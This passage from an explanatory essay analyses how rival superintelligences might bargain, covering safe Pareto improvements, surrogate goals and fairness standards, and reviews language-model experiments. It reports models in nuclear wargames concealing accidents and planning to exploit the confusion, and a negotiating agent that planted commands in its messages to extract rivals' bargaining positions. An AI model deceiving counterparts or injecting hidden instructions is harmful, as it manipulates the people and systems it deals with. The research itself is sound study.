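The players choose "dare" or "swerve" on paper, and the agreement determines what they actually do. The extra value comes from having Player 2 concede completely, which it would never do alone. Conceding gives Player 1 a payoff of 8 and Player 2 nothing. If only Player 1 dares on paper, Player 2 concedes and Player 1 gives it 3 of the 8, leaving Player 1 with 5. If both dare on paper, they hold a lottery with a 5/12 chance of a real crash, and otherwise both swerve.

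Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. This rescaling doesn't change the game's strategy, so each player should still dare only if it is more than 5/6 sure that the other will swerve. Two players who each expect to win can both sign, because neither gives up any of the payoff it expects. They couldn't just agree to treat a crash as a draw worth 3 each, because Player 2 would then have no reason to swerve, and a Player 1 who had expected 5 would be worse off signing.

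For this to work, the two sides must be able to make binding joint commitments, and each must believe that the other will play the new game as it would have played the old one. A looser agreement to fight less destructively could backfire. In the earlier example of two systems committing to demand 60, suppose war would leave each with only 10. Each would then commit a quarter of the time, they would fight in about 6% of cases, and the average loss across all cases would be 5 units. If they agreed to fight a milder war that left each with 35, they would commit more often, fight in 44% of cases and lose about 13 units on average. If they agreed to the milder war but still committed only a quarter of the time, the average loss would fall to about 2.

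DiGiovanni therefore expects systems to join such an agreement only if joining doesn't encourage their rivals to demand more. That is hard to check because it depends on what the rivals would have demanded otherwise.

The parties may also disagree about which SPI to use, since some favour one side more than the other. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several kinds of SPI on 50,000 randomly generated two-player games of each size, from three to nine options per player. When players could promise payments to each other, SPIs were much more common and brought larger gains. But payments also tended to make it harder to agree on one SPI, because they gave the players more ways to divide the gains. An earlier paper, *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025), found that even working out whether a game has an SPI is computationally hard in some settings.

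Players can also create an SPI by selling a bet to an outsider. Suppose conceding isn't an option, so that every outcome except a crash is worth 6 in total. The players sell a contract that pays 24 if both choose to dare. When that happens, they swerve instead of crashing, pay the buyer the 24 units this saves, and are left with −9 each, the same as if they had crashed. Their incentives haven't changed, but they keep what the buyer paid for the contract. Two superintelligences that controlled everything between them might have nobody to sell it to.

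According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026*, outside experts at a February 2026 workshop stressed that the proposals for encouraging AI companies to use SPIs needed more conceptual work.

### Harmless things to threaten

Surrogate goals apply the same idea to threats. A system with a surrogate goal reacts to a threat to do something harmless, such as simulating clouds, exactly as it would to a threat against something it really values. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the proposal to unpublished 2016 work by Oesterheld and the name to a 2017 blog post by Baumann.

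Suppose B wants 20 units from A and would normally threaten to destroy one of A's datacentres. If A is just as likely to give in to a threat to simulate clouds, B can make that threat instead and expect the same result. If A refuses, B simulates clouds and the datacentre survives. The paperclip maximiser in the earlier example used a version of this trick when it made itself hate green paperclips.

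B has to believe that A will give in as readily to the harmless threat as to the real one, and B has to lose less by carrying out the harmless one. A may not need to rewrite its goals, as long as it reliably acts as if it had. But if A sets its demands knowing that it will later adopt a surrogate goal, it has little to fear from threats and may ask for too much. DiGiovanni suggests that surrogate goals may therefore work only if a system adopts them before making any other commitments about bargaining.

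Developers could rule out surrogate goals by accident. For example, they might sensibly forbid an AI from changing its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed all the humans, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal.

### Fallbacks and flexible standards

Another remedy is to plan for a clash in advance. Clifton suggests layers of conditional commitments, in which the parties turn to a second bargaining procedure if their original demands are incompatible, a third if that fails, and so on. For instance, A and B could agree to toss a coin between their two demands, which would give them average scores of about (63.3, 73.3).

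The layers help only if both sides have chosen compatible procedures, and a badly chosen procedure rewards stubbornness. If A knew about the coin toss in advance, it could demand all 100 points. A would then be equally likely to get 100 or 60, for an average of 80, and B's average would fall to 40.

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, design programs with a more careful fallback, called renegotiation. Each program first bargains as its owner originally intended. If both sides could do better than the result, the programs propose alternatives and adopt one if their proposals match. In an example from DiGiovanni's agenda, two agents negotiate over the values of a joint successor. One demands 50% and the other 80%, and one of them would respond to the clash by setting off a doomsday device. With renegotiation, they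 would still fight for control, but without the device.

The agenda reports that, under certain conditions, each agent would choose to take part and would do at least as well as if it had given in completely to the other's demands. A would score at least 60 and B at least 66.7, the same pair of scores as in Armstrong's proposal. A would fall short of its demand by at most 6.7 points and B by at most 13.3, instead of losing everything. The programs don't encourage greed, because each side rejects any fallback that gives its rival more than the rival originally demanded.

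The result holds only if both agents can condition their behaviour on each other's programs. It also depends on assumptions about their beliefs that DiGiovanni wants to relax or understand better. He worries that an agent that refuses to take part might bargain more aggressively against those that do.

A system could also accept more than one standard of fairness. Julian Stastny and colleagues proposed norm-adaptive policies, which adjust to the standard the other side uses, provided both sides find it acceptable. If A accepts both the Nash and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, it can make a deal with a B that accepts only Nash. But A gets 60 from this deal instead of 66.7, so it loses out by being flexible whenever it meets a stubborn rival. If every system responded by becoming stubborn, they could again fail to agree on a standard.

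### Would superintelligences converge on one standard?

Some people hope that capable systems would work out the correct principles of fairness together, or at least find some that both could accept. It would be enough for them to notice that one standard was more obvious than the rest, without proving that it was uniquely rational. *Ultimatum Game* reports that 85% of human proposers offer at least $4 out of $10, and that people almost always accept $5. A system that expects to meet many others would also gain by using the standard that most of them use.

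The systems might also inherit a shared standard for judging deals. Rivals trained on much the same human writing could pick up similar ideas of fairness, and CLR suggests that developers might all install the same bargaining module from a third party simply because it performed well.

But the even split of $10 is obvious because there is only one thing to count. Rival superintelligences would have to decide whether to count hardware, energy or utility, and whether the stronger side deserves more. In the running example, A would argue for Kalai–Smorodinsky and B for Nash, so choosing a standard is another bargaining problem between the same two sides. CLR describes this as "incompatibility problems all the way down". A commitment made early in a system's development might also stop it from changing its mind later, however good the arguments.

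Humans haven't fully converged on what counts as fair either. CLR cites a 2005 study by Joseph Henrich and colleagues of the ultimatum game in fifteen small-scale societies, where average offers ranged from 25% to 57% of the sum being split. Average offers from Western university students are usually between 42% and 48%. Most studies also find that people cooperate less with members of other cultures than with members of their own, although distrust of strangers could explain that even if their standards were the same. Independently developed AI systems could differ at least as much, since they wouldn't even share a biology.

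Rough agreement therefore seems plausible for systems with similar training, and much less certain for systems developed separately. Rough agreement may be enough if both systems have a good fallback, since they then lose little when their standards differ slightly. If they are bound to rigid demands, they can lose everything over the same difference. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict overall, but thinks many of the arguments for this are overconfident.

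Agreement would be easiest before anyone knew which standard favoured whom. CLR argues that human developers are therefore better placed to agree than their future AIs, since they can see the value of avoiding a war but can't tell which standard would get their own system a larger share. They probably couldn't write a standard directly into a neural network, but they could coordinate on training rewards and environments, or build a single joint system. In CLR's simple model, the developers are almost sure to coordinate only if one is clearly ahead, because the other can then see the leader's choice and match it. In a close race, which is also most likely to produce several superintelligences of similar strength, each developer may lock in its own approach before seeing the other's.

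## What present AI systems do in negotiations and simulated crises

Researchers have set today's language models against each other, which nobody can do with superintelligences. Some of the results are relevant to the three points where deals were likely to fail: disclosure, commitment and agreement on terms.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Payne's work followed a 2024 wargame study by Rivera and colleagues.

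One state had better nuclear forces and the other had a much larger army. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the rival's next move, announced what they intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They moved simultaneously and chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's cities. The side that escalated further gained territory, roughly in proportion to how much further it had escalated, and a big enough lead won the game outright. In nine games the only time limit was 40 turns, and the other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

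At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% reached strategic nuclear threats, meaning threats against major cities. Full strategic nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose something slightly less drastic, but the simulation escalated its choice, as it sometimes did to represent accidents.

Eight of the 30 options were concessions, starting with symbolic gestures of restraint. In about 650 choices, no model chose one, even when it was losing badly. The most accommodating action any model took was to pull its forces back to their pre-crisis positions, which happened 45 times.

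This is weak evidence on whether rival AI systems can agree on terms rather than fight, because the rules left very little to bargain over. Payne says that one side's gain was the other's loss, which corresponds to a goal overlap of −1, where the bargaining range disappears. One scenario told the models that there was "no partial victory". They could not propose a binding split or hold a lottery, so a concession just gave away territory. The contest wasn't perfectly zero-sum, because both sides could still lose everything in an all-out exchange. Even so, a model that never conceded was mostly responding to the rules of the game.

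### Credibility without commitment

The models in Payne's study could make any threat or promise, but nothing forced them to carry it out, so they had to rely on reputation.

GPT-5.2 did roughly what it had announced 75% of the time, Claude 72% and Gemini 50%. Claude matched its announcements 84% of the time at the lowest levels of escalation, but at higher levels, 60% to 70% of its actions went further than it had announced. Its rivals never adapted to this pattern, although each turn's prompt included a record of what Claude had recently announced and done.

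GPT-5.2 had a different problem. In games without a deadline, its restraint was credible, so its rivals escalated, and it lost all four of these games. Payne reports a similar result from his earlier work with Baptiste Alloui-Cros on repeated prisoner's dilemmas, where OpenAI's models were highly cooperative and did disastrously against hostile opponents.

GPT-5.2 won six of the eight games that had a deadline. In one of them it showed restraint for 18 turns. After Gemini dismissed its warnings as a bluff, GPT-5.2 launched multiple tactical nuclear strikes just before time ran out.

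These win rates are weak evidence on their own, since a model with an even chance in every game would lose four in a row one time in 16. The change in behaviour is stronger evidence. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with deadlines. However, in some of the deadline scenarios, the models were also told that their regime was about to fall or that the enemy was about to launch a first strike. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

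High credibility didn't reliably prevent nuclear escalation either. Two copies of Claude rated each other as highly credible, but they went nuclear by turn 4 and the game ended in seven turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 rated each other just as credible and played all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Threats usually failed too. The models made 285 explicit conditional threats, and the rival de-escalated on the next turn after 27% of them. After actual nuclear use, rivals de-escalated 18% of the time according to the paper's main text and 14% according to a count in its appendix.

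These results show how a few models behave when they can't make binding commitments. Superintelligences might have the same problem, but they might also be able to read each other's code or build something to enforce their agreements, and the game didn't allow either.

Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games, and only the side that had the accident knew it was one. The models were prompted to consider telling their rivals, but none ever did, and the rivals took the accidents for deliberate aggression. Some models planned to exploit the confusion. Gemini, for instance, reasoned that an accident had made it look more reckless than it was, and that it could use this to secure its gains.

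The models kept quiet, but an explanation might not have helped. A deliberate attacker could also claim that its attack was an accident, and the game gave neither side any way to prove such a claim. B's claims about its own strength were not credible in Fearon's model for the same reason.

### A large bargaining competition

AI agents look much less warlike when they have something to trade. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition, run by researchers at MIT and elsewhere, in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for a negotiating agent. All the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, and each negotiated with every other.

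In about 120,000 negotiations, AI systems bargained over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease or a job offer, and either side could walk away. Any change in the price of the chair helped one side exactly as much as it hurt the other. The lease and the job involved several issues, so both sides could gain if each gave way on what mattered less to it.

The researchers had another model score each set of instructions for warmth and dominance. Warm agents reached agreement more often but got less out of the deals they made. Dominant agents got more for themselves from a deal, though the two sides together got less. Choosing a fairness standard involves a similar dilemma, because a stubborn system gets better deals than a flexible one but fewer of them.

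The overall winner had instructions to prepare at length before speaking, and it worked out its goals, when to walk away and what the other side probably cared about. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations, and did better than 93% of the agents at claiming value for itself and better than 99% at creating value for both sides together. Its agreement rate was among the highest, so most agents must have failed to reach a deal in roughly a fifth or more of their negotiations. Some of those failures may have been sensible, since it is right to walk away from a bad enough offer.

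The agent that claimed the most for itself cheated by planting commands in its messages that made its counterparts reveal their bargaining positions. It then pressed them whenever they offered less than they had revealed they could give. The counterparts rated the experience among the worst 4% in the competition. The overall winner's instructions included safeguards against this kind of attack.

This matters for the conditional disclosure schemes described earlier, which assume that a system decides what to reveal and when. A rival that can extract the information with a cleverly worded message doesn't have to offer anything in return. A superintelligence would presumably be much harder to trick, but its rival would also be much better at deception.

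The competition probably overstates how readily rival superintelligences would agree. Agents that run on the same model are likely to have similar ideas of a reasonable price, and two independently built systems might not. The stakes were also low, since an agent that failed to agree only went without the chair, and none of them could seize it. Each negotiation ended once the agents reached a deal, so none had a chance to break it afterwards.

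### Games with readable strategies

In other experiments, the players have a way to see what the rival will do, which Payne's models lacked. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether language models can understand a rival's program. They showed models 239 programs for playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and 84% when they replaced every name in the code with gibberish.

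That is close to the 86% accuracy needed in the earlier example for a test of B's strength to change A's offer. But the programs were short, and whoever wrote them had no particular reason to mislead a reader. Models also made more mistakes about programs that used random numbers, which is a problem for any rule under which a system refuses unfair offers with a certain probability.

The researchers then had agents running on the model Kimi-K2 write programs of their own. Each program received the rival's code as an input before it played, as in the theory of program equilibrium. After ten moves, each agent could look at the other's code and write a new program. They did this ten times per match.

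Some agents were told only to maximise their score. A second group was told to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third was allowed to deceive its rival where that helped. Agents of all three kinds generally scored best against the second group. The other two groups exploited it only moderately, and the agents allowed to deceive didn't do much better than their opponents.

The agents' programs relied on reading the rival's code mostly in the first round, and much less after that. In later rounds, the agents switched to reacting to what the rival had done before, and the researchers judged only about 10% of the later programs to be unrelated to it. That may work well in a game with many rounds, but in a war that happens only once, there is no record to react to.

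Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated a population in which more successful kinds of agent spread, to see which would do well in the long run. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. In the Coin Game, where players collect coins on a grid and lose points when a rival takes coins of their colour, agents that simply maximised their score took over. Letting agents read each other's code made cooperation possible, consistent with the theory, but did not guarantee it.

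This experiment bears on both disclosure and commitment, although the commitment was very brief. An author had to keep a program for ten moves and could then replace it. The problem is similar to that of B promising to hand over 65 units tomorrow, except that here a broken promise meant losing only a few points.

Human programmers have also found it hard to use a rival's code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs could read their opponents' source code. The top three finishers ignored the code and played randomly.

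Glass replaced programs with strategies written in ordinary English. One player has a sum of money and can either split it evenly with the other or keep it all. A language model reads both strategies and works out which choice the first player's strategy implies. The players then switch roles. Keeping the money rather than splitting it raises a player's utility by about 0.7 units and lowers the other's by about 3.4, because the game assumes strongly diminishing returns.

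Nine strategies played each other. The winner shared with any strategy that would share with it. The selfish strategy, which always kept the money, came last because only the unconditionally generous strategy shared with it. The generous strategy came second to last because four of the other eight kept the money when they played it, much as PrudentBot would.

The second- and third-placed strategies are the most relevant to whether rivals could agree on terms. One refused to share with anyone who was generous to exploiters. The other treated each player as that player would treat someone who always shares. Both were willing to cooperate, but each one's rule led it to punish the other, so when they met they got about 4.1 units each instead of 6.9. Complete transparency didn't help because their standards were incompatible.

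The strategies existed before the model read them, so the tournament tests which policies do well if everyone can read them. It doesn't show that a language model, let alone a superintelligence, would choose one of those policies.

### From role-play to superintelligence

All these experiments used models much weaker than a superintelligence. That is an obvious limitation, but most of the difficulties would remain even if the same experiments used a much stronger model.

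The players' goals came from the people running the experiments. Payne's models were told to lead a country, and the agents in the MIT competition differed only in their instructions. In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's games, agents tried to deceive when instructed to and mostly avoided it when instructed not to. These results are useful evidence about how well models carry out an assigned role. But a superintelligence's conduct would depend on goals it acquired in training, and researchers can't yet reliably identify such goals even in current models. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) note in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that when they say an agent "negotiates", they are describing how it behaves, without implying that it has humanlike intentions.

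Role-play can also affect the results in small ways. Payne's prompts described one of the leaders as unpredictable and dramatic, with a decision style of "intuitive with bravado". Gemini later described this style as its own and as a tool it used on purpose. Payne replies that the models behaved very differently from one another, even though they had the same profiles and played both leaders. So the prompt didn't determine everything, but the models may have been role-playing the same part in different ways.

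The models' training data also included a great deal of human writing about strategy. Their responses referred to credibility, windows of opportunity and rungs on the escalation ladder without much prompting, which Payne takes as a sign of sophisticated reasoning. It may be, but a model trained on the work of Cold War strategists would use their terms whether or not their ideas guided its choices. Payne suggests that the same literature might explain why the models treated tactical nuclear weapons casually. Language models don't imitate human strategists exactly, since those in another wargame were more aggressive than human experts.

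A similar doubt applies to cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's agents soon settled on variants of tit for tat, the strategy of copying the other player's last move. In the Coin Game, which has no equally well-known strategy, cooperative agents died out in the simulated population. The two games differ in other ways, so this is only suggestive. Still, it would be unwise to assume from language models' cooperation in such a familiar game that superintelligences would cooperate in an unfamiliar conflict.

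The simulated crises also had no real stakes, and some of the models may have treated them as fiction. This could bias the results in either direction, since models might be more reckless when the destruction is imaginary, or more accommodating when they have nothing real to gain.

Finally, small changes in a question can change the answer. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models for recommendations in 151 nuclear-policy scenarios, about half of them crises that might escalate. Each model answered each prompt five times, with the options in random order. In the crisis scenarios, all five answers agreed for only 43% of the prompts. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when they were advising North Korea. Three chose them more often after the researchers added sentences saying that the country's survival was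 in danger and mentioning a nuclear strike. Jensen and colleagues also cite work by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

No model in this benchmark recommended actual nuclear use in more than 1.9% of its answers to crisis scenarios, whereas nuclear use was almost universal in Payne's games. The choice of models explains some of this difference, but GPT-5.2 was tested in both studies. The models in Payne's games also faced a live opponent over many turns, under rules that rewarded whoever escalated further. Neither result is a good estimate of how warlike AI systems are in general.

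### What a better experiment would need

An experiment can test whether AI systems would reach a deal only if it makes one possible. The simplest design is a contest with a known bargaining range in which the players can propose any split. The earlier example, in which B is strong with probability 25%, would work. If A follows the theory, war should break out in a quarter of the games, or in 2.5% of them if A has a test of B's strength that is right 90% of the time. In 21 games, that would be about five wars without the test and one or none with it, so even an experiment as small as Payne's could detect the difference.

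Researchers could study commitment by running games in which B's power grows and letting B bind itself in only some of them. To study agreement on terms, they could pair systems from different developers, which are less likely to share a standard of fairness than 253 copies of GPT-4o-mini. Changing one feature at a time would show which feature causes the wars.

The goals would be harder to arrange. Ideally, they would come from training and show up in the systems' behaviour on unrelated tasks, so that researchers could check before the contest that the systems pursued different things. The prize should be something useful for those goals, such as computing time for a later task, but the amount would have to be small for safety.

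Researchers should also present the same contest as a nuclear crisis, a dispute between companies and a plain table of numbers. If the rate of war depends mostly on the story, the experiment is measuring how models respond to the story. Jensen and colleagues recommend repeating every run, changing the order of the options and the identity of the actors, and checking whether the options leave out answers that models would otherwise give. That last check would have been especially useful in Payne's game, where players could only escalate, return to the starting line or make one-sided concessions.

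The most informative experiment would repeat these tests with a series of increasingly capable models. The case for negotiation predicts that wars caused by mistaken estimates will become rarer as reasoning improves. The theory of private information predicts that wars caused by sensible gambles won't become rarer unless the systems also get better at proving what they know. The experiment could separate these causes by giving both sides all the facts in some games and hiding one side's strength from the other in the rest. If wars became rare in both kinds of game, the case for negotiation would be much stronger, but it would still depend on extending the trend to rivals far more capable than the systems tested and with far more to win.
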